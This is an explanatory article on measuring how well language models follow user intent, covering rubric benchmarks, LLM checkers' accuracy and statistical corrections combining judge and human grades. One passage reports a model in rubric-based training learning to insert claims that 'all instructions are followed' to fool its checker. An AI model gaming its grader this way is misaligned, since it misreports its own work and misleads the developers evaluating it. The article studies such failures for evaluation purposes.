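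Most of these studies also compare the judge with people who didn't make the request. Chatbot Arena voters judge responses to their own requests, and Yang and colleagues included a sample of about 2,000 of their votes. The best judge matched 74.2% of them, which is within the range of agreement for the Berkeley students who rejudged Arena votes, though the students' comparisons were more lopsided. A good judge may be about as good as a careful stranger at telling which response the user preferred, but both are wrong about a substantial share of users.

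## Can the intent be written down before the model answers?

Even a careful stranger often misjudges which response a user preferred, partly because the stranger doesn't know what the request was for. One remedy is to have the person who makes the request also write down what a good response must do. For the email about Friday's meeting, the list might be:

- Does the email decline Friday's meeting?
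- Is it at most 80 words long?
- Does it give no reason?
- Is it polite?
- Is it ready to send, with no preamble?
- Does it avoid inviting questions about the reason?

This list is a rubric, and each question in it is a criterion. A model checks every response against each criterion in turn. The last criterion rules out the email that ends "call me and I'll explain". Only the sender, who has a job interview on Friday, would think to add it.

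Each request needs human work only once, however many models are tested. Checking a response against a rubric is also easier than judging it as a whole, because the checker doesn't have to guess what the sender wanted. A rubric for an email serves roughly the same purpose as a reference answer for an exam question in answer matching.

### AdvancedIF

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues at Meta, 2025) applied this idea to 1,645 dialogues of three types. One type depends on a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts.

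| Type of dialogue | Dialogues | Average turns | Average criteria | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request with six or more instructions | 402 | 1 | 7.44 | 86.9% |
| Earlier instructions still apply | 736 | 7.69 | 6.08 | 73.9% |
| System prompt sets the rules | 507 | 11.21 | 9.81 | 72.8% |

Experts from Surge AI wrote all the requests. For the longer dialogues, they chatted with a model and wrote the final request in response to its replies. The expert who wrote a request also wrote up to 20 criteria for it, which other people then reviewed. Having the same person write the request and the criteria is the main advantage over hiring separate graders.

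OpenAI's o3-mini checks each criterion separately. If v is 1 for a criterion that the response meets and 0 for one that it breaks, the result for a response with d criteria is:

result = v₁ × v₂ × ... × v_d

A single failed criterion makes the product zero. GPT-5 had the highest average across the three types, 77.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 74.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 63.8%, which fell to 58.2% when it reasoned as little as possible.

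The test contains about 12,400 criteria. Checking them by hand, at an assumed one minute each, would take over 200 hours for each model graded, so using a model as the checker is much more practical.

One rubric in the paper shows how strict the scoring is. The user asks for five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, sorted by how long they take, with each trail's name in a bold, italic and underlined header. One response met six of the seven criteria, but it would score zero because its headers were bold but not italic or underlined.

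None of the seven criteria covers whether the hiking times are correct, so a response with invented times would probably pass. He et al. deliberately avoided requests that also tested other abilities, such as factual accuracy.

He and colleagues also avoided requests with an ambiguous intention, and they kept a request only if a model had failed it. The 77.9% therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-5 satisfies ordinary users. Selecting difficult requests makes the score lower than it would be on everyday ones, while leaving out vague requests probably makes it higher. The people who wrote the requests knew what they meant, but most of them presumably had no use for the answer, because they were trying to trip up a model.

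### Criteria for what a request implies

AdvancedIF's criteria come from the instructions in the dialogue, so they mostly cover what the user stated. Surge AI later built a test with more criteria for what users leave unsaid. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), which describes the test, gives the example of a user who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A list of beginner's vocabulary would answer the request literally but would not help this person.

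To avoid rewarding such answers, the people who write the criteria first restate in their own words what the user wants and why. They also read several models' responses before they start, so the intent isn't entirely written down before a model answers. This is sensible, because people often discover what they want by seeing something they don't want. The sender of the email might not think to forbid an offer to meet on Saturday instead until a model makes one.

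The public version of this test has 75 requests and 1,559 criteria, or about 21 per request. It also covers newer models than the AdvancedIF paper does. On June 3, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 40.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 38.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 4.9%.

These scores are low partly because a model must meet every criterion to pass a request. If each criterion had the same chance of success and failures were independent, a model that met 96% of criteria would pass about 40% of requests, and one that met 86% would pass about 5%. So GPT-5.4 may have been only about 10 points behind the leader on individual criteria. With 75 requests, a score of 40% has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so the order of the top few models is very uncertain.

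According to Mehta and colleagues, OpenAI's medical test HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, an average of nearly ten per conversation. The criteria cover accuracy, communication and awareness of context, so HealthBench tests factual accuracy, which AdvancedIF leaves out.

A physician can also add criteria that the user couldn't have written. Someone who asks about a headache may not know which symptoms would make it an emergency, but a physician can require the response to mention them. This criterion serves the user's interests, which Gabriel pointed out can differ from their intentions. A worried patient might want reassurance in plain words, and the physician might not think to include that.

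Experts are expensive, so a model could write the criteria too. He and colleagues trained one on thousands of expert rubrics and compared its criteria with those of human writers on new requests. They used the F1 score, which combines *precision* (here, the share of the model's criteria that the expert had also written) and *recall* (the share of the expert's criteria that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

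Training raised F1 from 0.639 to 0.790. That may be good enough for producing training data, but a model that misses an unstated requirement when answering a request may well also miss it when writing the rubric. Mehta and colleagues cite work that found an accuracy gap of roughly 27 points between human-written and model-written rubrics when the same judge used both.

### How a checker's mistakes add up

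Requiring every criterion magnifies the checker's mistakes as well as the model's. Suppose a checker wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that a response meets, and its mistakes are independent. A perfect model would then score:

0.98^7.44 ≈ 86%

This is for AdvancedIF's single requests, which average 7.44 criteria. The perfect model would score 82% on the system-prompt dialogues, which average 9.81 criteria, and 65% with 21 criteria.

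GPT-5's actual score on the single requests was 86.9%. If o3-mini's mistakes were independent, GPT-5 could hardly have scored that high if o3-mini had wrongly failed much more than 2% of the criteria that GPT-5 met. Mistakes that cluster on a few badly worded requests could be more common without lowering the score as much.

A checker can also overlook broken criteria. Suppose it misses 30% of them and wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that a response meets. Suppose also that 70% of a model's responses meet every criterion and the rest each break one. The first group passes 86% of the time and the second about 26% of the time, so the score is 0.70 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.26 ≈ 68%. This is close to the true 70%, although the checker misjudges about 18% of the responses.

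Errors that cancel out like this have little effect on an average, but they would be a serious problem for anyone who wants to know which responses failed. They also may not cancel for a different model. A model that breaks more criteria gives the checker more chances to overlook something, so its score will tend to be too high. A nearly perfect model's score will tend to be too low, so the test would understate the difference between the two.

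### How accurately models check a criterion

He et al. compared o3-mini's verdicts with those of human experts and found an F1 of 0.723. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.515 before they trained it on expert verdicts and 0.728 afterward. Three later studies tested many more models.

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, collected 3,486 verdicts on single criteria, nearly two-thirds of them from AdvancedIF. They began with over 20,000 criteria, had four models check them, and threw out every criterion on which all four agreed. The four models then checked the remaining criteria again, one at a time. If the models now agreed, the case went into an easy set. If they still disagreed, two stronger models reviewed their arguments, and the case went into a hard set if those two agreed.

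Pan and colleagues report *balanced accuracy*, the average of a checker's accuracy on criteria that responses met and its accuracy on criteria that they broke. A checker that passed everything would get 50%. o3-mini scored 87.2% on the easy set and 70.2% on the hard set. GPT-4o, which many tests had used as their checker, fell from 84.4% to 56.0%.

These figures understate how well the checkers usually do, because the study left out the criteria on which the models had agreed immediately. The labels are also imperfect. Two people who checked a sample of 160 agreed with them 85% of the time, so even a flawless checker might not score much above 85%. OpenAI's o3 had the best score on the hard set, 84.8%, but it was one of the two models that decided those labels.

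*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used human labels, except where an existing program could check a requirement. Twenty-two students read responses to 842 requests and marked which requirements each response met. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, had an F1 of 0.909 for recognising requirements that a response met, but only 0.681 for broken ones. A checker would score 0.67 if it flagged 80 requirements as broken and 60 of them were among the 100 that really were. A new group of people scored 0.923 and 0.744, so they also found broken requirements harder to recognise.

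The study also tested whether rubrics help a model put several responses in the right order. It ranked one response above another only if it did at least as well on every requirement and better on at least one, which avoids having to decide whether politeness matters more than length. Kendall's tau with this ranking was:

| Checker | With a list of requirements | Comparing whole responses |
|---|---|---|
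| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 |

The list helped all three, and it helped more in long conversations, where a judge might otherwise overlook an instruction from an earlier turn. Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.609 with the list, compared with 0.755 for people. Checkers did best on numbers and formats, which a program can often check anyway, and were furthest behind people on style and suitability for the situation. They also did worse on responses from stronger models, so checking is likely to get harder as models improve.

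In *IF-CRITIC*, much the same team (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained a specialised checker. They say it checks requirements better than o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro.

The most encouraging results come from much longer pieces of work. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 checkers on 2,458 criteria. Some applied to research reports averaging 7,100 tokens. The rest applied to records of a model working on software, which averaged 49,400 tokens and included every command and failed attempt. Two groups of people labelled every criterion, and the researchers rechecked the cases where they disagreed. The best checkers were about as accurate as the people:

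| Material | Best checker | Balanced accuracy | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| Software work | GPT-5.4 | 89.4% | 90.5% |

The scores were higher partly because Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were vague, subjective or impossible to check from the record. Rubric writers can do the same, but they might have to drop questions such as "Is it polite?" The best checkers were also newer than most of those in the other two studies.

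Many of the checkers' mistakes in this study came from accepting partial evidence as enough or demanding something the criterion didn't ask for. Clearer wording may prevent some of these mistakes. At Surge AI, the phrase "his heart" failed a criterion against alliteration in a poem, so the criterion's writer specified that only repeated stressed opening sounds counted. The writers test each criterion by editing a response so that the right verdict changes, and seeing whether the checker's verdict changes too.

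Checking the criteria one at a time can also improve accuracy. Pan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 82.2% when it checked each criterion separately and 70.4% when it checked the whole list at once. Peng and colleagues found that checking four or five together lowered every tested model's accuracy on software work, often by more than 10 points. The drawback is that a request with ten criteria needs ten calls to the checker, which has to reread the whole response each time.

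The choice of checker can affect a score more than the difference between two tested models. Pan and colleagues had three checkers grade the same responses from a small Qwen model. When the checkers graded the whole rubric at once and gave no reasoning, the responses scored 80% with GPT-4o as the checker and 55% with GPT-5.1. When the checkers graded each item separately and gave reasoning, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%. A rubric score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which checker produced it and how.

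### Training a model to satisfy the rubric

Developers also use rubrics as rewards in training, so a model can raise its reward by exploiting the checker. He et al. trained Llama 4 Maverick with a reward of 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 otherwise. In early attempts, the model learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the checker sometimes accepted them as true. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric, one against such remarks and one against unfinished responses. They say this solved the problem, and the model's score on AdvancedIF rose from 51.4% to 58.1%.

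Mehta and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on about 900 of Surge AI's requests, and its AdvancedIF score rose from 28.2% to 36.6%. Surge AI also supplied the experts who wrote AdvancedIF, though Mehta and colleagues call the benchmark independent. So the model may have learned something about how that company's experts write criteria. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model's score on MultiChallenge, a different group's test of long conversations, also rose, from 41.1% to 51.2%.

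Models assigned all these scores, so some of the gains could come from getting better at satisfying a model grader. But a rubric is at least harder to exploit than a word counter. A one-word reply of "No." meets the email's length limit but fails the politeness criterion, and a developer who finds a new exploit can add a criterion against it.

### Questions that leave something out

A rubric works best when someone knows what the user wants, but many real questions are vague. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 653 questions with pictures from Korean online forums. One user had taken a hook off the ceiling and asked, "How do I remove this?" A model rewrote each question to spell out what it meant, and people corrected the rewrites. The hook question became one about the metal fitting that remains after someone detaches a white ceiling hook.

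The criteria came from answers on the forums, preferably ones the asker had accepted. This is a good way to find out what someone wanted when the question doesn't say, but it only works once somebody has answered. A model turned each answer into a list of one to five criteria, which people then corrected. GPT-5-mini graded the responses against these criteria, giving half marks for any that a response partly met.

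| Model | Original question | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 21.2% | 43.0% |

The smallest model gained the most, perhaps because the larger ones could already infer much of what the user meant. Web search raised GPT-5's score on the original questions by 7.6 points, while rewriting the questions to be clearer raised it by 9.6 without search.

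Choi and colleagues attribute the gains to the vagueness of the original questions, but the rewritten versions also contain information from the pictures. For example, one user asked whether there were more than "those 3 baby dragons", and the rewritten version included the names of the video game and the quest. A model that understood the original question might still not have recognised the game. Some of the improvement therefore comes from giving the model facts, and the study doesn't separate this from improvement due to better understanding of what the user wanted. The questions were also unusually hard, because the researchers had removed those that three older models answered well.

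### Asking the user what they want

The best response to a vague request is often a question. If someone types "Tell them I can't make Friday" and has two meetings that day, the assistant should probably ask which one they mean.

To reward clarifying questions only when they are needed, a test can pair a vague request with a complete version of it. The model should ask about the first and carry out the second. Without the complete version, a model could get a perfect score by asking a question every time, which would infuriate users.

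Whether a question is worthwhile depends on how likely the model is to guess right and how much the question would bother the user. Let a correct response be worth 1 and a wrong one 0, let p be the chance that the best guess is right, and let c be the cost of answering a question. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is better when:

1 − c > p

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and asking a question first subtracts 0.2. The model should then guess if it would be right 90% of the time, but ask if it would be right only half the time. A mistake that can't be undone, such as cancelling the wrong flight, would score far below 0, so asking is better even when the model is fairly sure. The test designer has to choose these values, and users differ in how much they mind questions.

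If the tested model asks a question, the test needs someone to answer it. A *simulated user* is a second model given a goal hidden from the tested model, such as declining the budget meeting without mentioning the interview. It starts with a vague request and reveals more when the tested model asks. A grader who knows the goal can then decide whether the final email achieves it. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, uses simulated users and compares the final state of a database with the one the goal requires, so the grading needs no judge.

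Hiding the goal lets the test include the purpose of a request. The weakness is that a model plays the user, and it may answer every question patiently and precisely, while a real user might ignore the question or change their mind. In an experiment by Chang and colleagues, a model's accuracy alone failed to predict how well people did with its help, which is a reason to check simulated users against real ones.

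Models perform worse when a request is spread over several messages, even if all the information eventually arrives. Mehta and colleagues cite a study by Philippe Laban and others (2025) in which performance dropped by an average of 39% when models had to work from incomplete requests over several turns.

### Choosing the instruction that produced a text

Multiple choice can also test whether a model understands an instruction. *Find the Intention of Instruction* (Moon, Seo and colleagues, 2024) introduced IoInst, in which a model reads a text and four instructions and chooses the instruction that the text follows. If the text were an email declining Friday's meeting, the right choice would be "Decline Friday's meeting", and a wrong one might be "Write a poem about a turtle".

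The task is difficult partly because the options are themselves instructions. If an option asks for a poem and the model writes one, it has misunderstood the user, who only asked it to choose an option. The test uses 631 texts and three types of wrong options, and random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Model | Unrelated instructions | Similar instructions | Same task, different details |
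|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 92.3% | 48.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.0% | 70.1% | 28.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.7% | 47.9% | 11.3% |

Mistral-7B could score below chance because it often didn't choose an option. When the four options were unrelated instructions, it chose one only 53.3% of the time, and often it carried out one of them instead. GPT-4o almost always chose an option. In the last column, the options all set the same task but differ in details such as the number of words or whether the text contains a comma. GPT-4o scored low there because it was bad at checking these details, a weakness that has little to do with recognising someone's intention.

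The models tested are now old, and the tests in the first two columns were already nearly too easy for GPT-4o. The researchers also used GPT-4o's mistakes to find and replace ambiguous options, which would tend to raise its score more than other models'. Because the right instruction is always on the list, IoInst can't show whether a model would work out an unstated purpose by itself.

### Staying within what the user authorised

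When a model can delete files or send messages, the user's intent includes limits on what the model may do. Few people would think to write "and don't read my other emails" when asking it to decline a meeting.

A test of whether the model stayed within the user's limits has to look at everything the model did, because the result may be perfect even if the model went too far to get it. Programs can check some limits by searching the record for files the model changed or addresses it contacted. This is reliable when the limits are clear, such as "change nothing outside this folder". It's less useful when the user never set a limit, or when the same action is fine in one situation and unacceptable in another.

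Rubrics can cover some of these cases. The software tasks that Peng and colleagues used include criteria for following system and project rules. In one example, based on a real case, a hidden rule forbade the model to reveal secret keys or to mention the rule itself. When a user asked for a key, the model refused but explained that a strict rule prevented it from complying. The checker approved this response because the key stayed secret, even though the model had mentioned the rule.

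The best checker of such rules, Claude Opus 4.7, had a balanced accuracy of 89.0%. That may be enough for comparing models, but it is a problem for finding rare violations. Suppose a model oversteps in 100 of 10,000 tasks, and the checker is right 89% of the time both when the model has overstepped and when it hasn't. It would catch 89 of the violations and raise 1,089 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 13 would be real, and people would have to read the records to find out which.

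## How many human judgements does a machine-graded test still need?

A machine judge that is often wrong about individual responses can still help estimate how often a model succeeds overall, if people also grade some of them. The judge grades thousands of responses, people grade a small random sample, and the evaluator uses the sample to work out how far off the judge's average is.

The correction is necessary because a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee an accurate average. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, point out that if a judge agrees with people on 85% of responses but all its mistakes go in the same direction, it could overestimate or underestimate a model's pass rate by 15 percentage points. The direction can also differ between models, so the judge could rank two models in the wrong order even if their true pass rates were almost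 30 points apart.

In an extreme case, a judge grades yes-or-no questions using its own answers as the key. If every tested model is right wherever the judge is right, and sometimes also where the judge is wrong, the judge ranks the models exactly backwards, because better models disagree with its answers more often.

### Correcting the judge's average

Statisticians call the usual correction *prediction-powered inference*. Suppose N responses have only a judge grade, and another n have both a judge grade and a human grade, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The estimated pass rate is:

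estimate = mean of judge over N responses + mean of (human − judge) over n responses

Take a model whose true pass rate is 70%. The judge passes 78% of its responses and agrees with people on 85%, so it must wrongly pass 11.5% of all responses and wrongly fail 3.5%. The second term is −0.08 on average, which brings the estimate down from 78% to 70%. This correction gives the right answer on average however bad the judge is, but a bad judge makes it less precise. Its variance is:

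Var(judge)/N + Var(human − judge)/n

Here the judge's grades have a variance of 0.78 × 0.22 ≈ 0.172. The difference between the human and judge grades has a variance of 0.15 − 0.08² ≈ 0.144. With 10,000 judge grades and 200 human grades, the standard error is:

√(0.172/10,000 + 0.144/200) ≈ 0.027

The 200 human grades alone would give a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/200) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. Adding the judge reduces the error to 2.7 points, the same as about 286 human grades would give without it.

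More judge grades would barely help. With a million of them, the 200 human grades would be as informative as 292 human grades alone, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about how wrong the judge is, and only human grades can reduce that.

The evaluator can do a little better by giving the judge less weight, using a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain human average. In this example, the best weight on the corrected estimate is 0.68, which lowers the standard error to 2.5 points, equivalent to about 325 human grades. With the best weight, using the judge is never worse than ignoring it, but the evaluator has to estimate that weight from the same few human grades, which adds some uncertainty.

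### Why the saving is often less than a factor of two

Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method can beat the weighted version if the human sample is random and the method uses nothing but the grades. The most it can save depends on ρ, the correlation between human and judge grades:

largest saving = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the example, ρ² is about 0.39, so judge grades can reduce the number of human grades needed by a factor of at most 1.65. Even with unlimited judge grades, 200 human grades would be as informative as about 330 without the judge.

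Their main result concerns judges that meet this condition:

0.5 ≤ judge's agreement with people ≤ model's true pass rate

For these judges, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the evaluator still needs at least half as many human grades as without a judge.

A judge that passes every response agrees with people exactly as often as the model succeeds, so a judge that meets the condition is no more accurate than one that passes everything, but it can still be useful. Suppose a model fails on 20 of 1,000 responses, and a judge flags all 20 failures along with 20 good responses. The judge's agreement with people and the model's pass rate are both 98%. The judge reduces the number of human judgements needed by a factor of 1.96, close to the limit, because it narrows the search to 40 responses, though it doesn't separate the 20 failures from the 20 good responses.

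Most judges that meet the condition would save fewer human judgements. If a model succeeds 90% of the time, and a judge catches half of the failures but wrongly fails 10% of all responses, the judge agrees with humans on 85% of responses. It then reduces the number of human judgements needed by a factor of only 1.12. The same limit applies to any cheap grader, including crowd workers who stand in for experts.

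The limit matters most for new models that are better than the available judges. It doesn't apply to the first example, where the judge agrees with people 85% of the time and the model succeeds 70% of the time. Dorner and colleagues extend the result to such cases, and the limit rises from two to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, as it does in that example. But the actual saving was at most 1.65, so a judge can be more accurate than the model and still not save much.

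Their experiments also rarely found savings above a factor of two. On MMLU, with judges that gave only right-or-wrong verdicts, the saving exceeded two only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged responses on MT-Bench, the saving was sometimes close to two but never reached it.

### When a judge can save more

The limit assumes that judging a response is about as hard as writing it. A reference answer can make judging much easier. In Chandak and colleagues' mathematics experiment, providing a reference answer raised DeepSeek-V3's agreement score, Scott's pi, from 0.72 to 0.98. Scott's pi can't be higher than the correlation, so these values imply that machine grading could reduce the number of human judgements needed by a factor of at least 2.1 without the reference answer and about 25 with it.

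A rubric can also make judging easier, though the saving then depends on how good the tested model is. The best checker that Peng and colleagues tried on research reports had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%. If it was equally accurate on criteria that a report met and criteria that it broke, the largest possible savings would be:

| Share of criteria the model meets | Largest saving |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 |
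| 90% | 2.4 |
| 97% | 1.5 |

The same checker saves less as models improve, because its false alarms start to outnumber the real failures.

Dividing a test by subject doesn't necessarily save more human judgements. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models on MMLU, it reduced the number of human judgements needed by less than a factor of two in all 57 subjects.

### Estimating the judge's error rates

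Another way to correct a judge is to estimate how often it passes good responses, s, and how often it passes bad ones, f, and then calculate:

pass rate = (share the judge passes − f) / (s − f)

In the first example, the judge passes 95% of good responses and 38.3% of bad ones, so the formula gives (0.78 − 0.383) / (0.95 − 0.383) ≈ 0.70. This estimate is also correct on average in large samples, but it uses the human grades only to estimate the judge's error rates, which wastes the direct information they contain about how often the model succeeds. With 200 human grades and 10,000 judge grades, the standard error is about 4.1 points, which is larger than if we used the human grades alone.

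Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested how often this method saves human work. Eight models judged one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, with the answer key taking the place of human grades. The method needed fewer human grades than checking a random sample in only 6 of the 56 pairings. The largest saving, 1.45, came when GPT-5.5 judged the far weaker Llama 3.1 8B. On MMMU-Pro, which has questions with images, no pairing saved anything. These figures leave out the extra work of finding enough right and wrong answers to estimate the error rates.

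Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it this way would require four times as many human grades. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that marked every answer correct would have been almost as accurate. Even in the six successful pairings, the judge saved money only if a human grade cost at least 9 cents in the best pairing and $21.55 in the worst.

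These results don't show that judges are useless in the other 50 pairings, because prediction-powered inference makes better use of the human grades.

A developer may only need to know whether a model's failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this that allows for the judge's mistakes. The test aims to keep the chance of approving a model that fails too often below a chosen level, such as 5%. It assumes that the judge is more likely to flag bad responses than good ones, and that both the human-graded and judge-graded responses are random samples of the model's work.

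Suppose the limit is 35% in the first example, where the true failure rate is 30%. The judge flags 61.7% of bad responses and 5% of good ones, so it would flag about 24.8% of responses from a model exactly at the limit. The test subtracts a margin for chance, including uncertainty about the judge's error rates, and approves the model only if the judge flags fewer than about 20.7% of its responses. The judge flags 22% of them, so the model fails the test.

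If the error rates were known exactly, the margin would be less than a point and the model would pass. Feng and colleagues call this loss the "Oracle Gap". They acknowledge that prediction-powered methods are better at recognising acceptable models, but argue that estimating the error rates explicitly helps developers choose a judge.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, April 2026) describes a method that uses the human grades to estimate both the pass rate and the judge's error rates. It keeps the error rates within plausible ranges calculated from the same grades. In the first example, 200 human grades would give a range of about 32% to 46% for the share of bad responses that the judge passes.

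They tested the method on detecting toxic comments and unsafe responses. It reduced the mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, by up to about 9% compared with methods such as prediction-powered inference. Adding roughly 10% more human grades would have a similar effect. Grouping responses by the judge's confidence and estimating separate error rates for each group reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were few human grades. However, the method introduces some bias, since the true error rates may fall outside the assumed ranges.

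Shen and colleagues show that the ceiling on savings disappears if the judge's error rates are known exactly. The saving is then 1 + (N/n) × ρ², so the 200 human grades in the first example would be worth over 4,000. However, measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model can bias the results. If the evaluator assumed that the judge passed 33% of bad responses when it really passed 38.3%, the estimated pass rate would be about 72.6% instead of 70%, and more judge grades wouldn't correct the error.

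### Planning the number of human grades

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, published a formula in May for deciding how many human grades to collect. Let n* be the number that would be enough without a judge, and let N be the total number of responses, all of which the judge grades. R² is an estimate of ρ² from a small pilot study. The number of responses that people need to grade is then:

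n = N / (1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²))

A test that would need 200 human grades (n*) without a judge needs only 65 if R² is 0.70 and the judge grades 2,000 responses. More judge grades can't reduce this below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here.

An R² of 0.70 is optimistic for a new model that is better than its judge. If R² were 0.50, the highest value possible under the condition in Dorner and colleagues' theorem, people would have to grade at least 100 responses. With the judge from the first example and 10,000 responses, they would have to grade about 123.

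The pilot study can also overestimate R². If it gives 0.70 when the true value is 0.50, the 65 human grades will give only the precision of about 126 human grades. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low estimate of R².

People can also grade more responses of the kinds the judge handles badly. In one of Kim's examples, the judge grades 500 responses of each of two kinds, with an R² of 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other. To match 200 human grades, people need to grade 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second. Compared with sampling both kinds at the same rate, this saved at most 12.9% of the human grading in the cases Kim examined, and about 2% when the judge was moderately good at both.

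An evaluator who wants a precise result may still need many human grades. For a model with a 70% pass rate, a standard error of 1 percentage point requires 2,100 human grades without a judge and at least 1,275 with the judge from the first example. Each new model needs its own human-graded sample, because the judge may make different mistakes on its responses.

### Choosing which responses people grade

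A tested model's confidence in its own answers can also help people decide which ones to check. In October, Choi, Kuai and colleagues grouped answers by stated confidence, checked a random sample from each group, and weighted the results by group size. This works even if the confidence figures are inaccurate, as long as they separate answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely to be.

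They simulated this with GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro. With 200 checked answers, the typical error was 2.46 points when the number checked from each group was proportional to the group's size. A simple random sample of 200 would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, so grouping reduced the error about as much as adding roughly a quarter more human grades would, without any judge. Checking equal numbers from every group raised the error to 4.56 points, because GPT-5.5 had stated high confidence in most of its answers and people therefore spent much of their time on small groups.

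Having people read only the answers that look doubtful finds more mistakes per hour, but it doesn't measure how often the other answers are wrong. Suppose people check 200 of 10,000 answers without sampling at random, and 70% of those pass. These grades alone show only that the overall pass rate is between 1.4% and 99.4%, because the other 9,800 answers could all be wrong or all be right. People can check doubtful answers more often, as long as every answer has some chance of selection and the evaluator adjusts for those chances when weighting the results.

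A random sample can also stop being random if graders skip unclear requests, as OpenAI told the InstructGPT contractors to do. Suppose a fifth of requests are unclear, and a judge's pass rate is 4 points too high on clear requests and 24 points too high on unclear ones, which makes it 8 points too high overall. If graders skip all the unclear requests, they will correct the pass rate by 4 points instead of 8. Grading more clear requests would narrow the margin of error around 4 points but wouldn't bring the correction closer to 8.

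### When the human grades are unreliable

All these methods treat the human grades as correct, but Choi, Kuai and colleagues show that grading errors can bias the result. If people pass 95% of good responses but also 30% of bad ones, a model with a true pass rate of 70% will appear to pass 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 ≈ 76% of the time. Prediction-powered inference will then correct the judge's estimate towards 76% instead of 70%. An evaluator who knows the graders' error rates can remove this bias, but the variance of the estimate becomes about 2.4 times as large. If the error rates are unknown, one human grade per response isn't enough to recover the true pass rate, so the evaluator needs repeated grades or an expert to settle disagreements.

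Where more than one verdict is reasonable, there may be no true pass rate, only the share of responses that a typical grader would pass. A random sample can still estimate that share, but disagreement between graders limits how much a machine judge can help. If two graders' verdicts have a kappa of k, and their pass rates are similar, even a judge that perfectly predicted the average grader couldn't reduce the number of human judgements needed by more than a factor of 1/(1 − k). The InstructGPT contractors' kappa was about 0.45, which would limit the reduction to a factor of about 1.8. Clearer grading instructions might raise that limit if they led people to agree more often.
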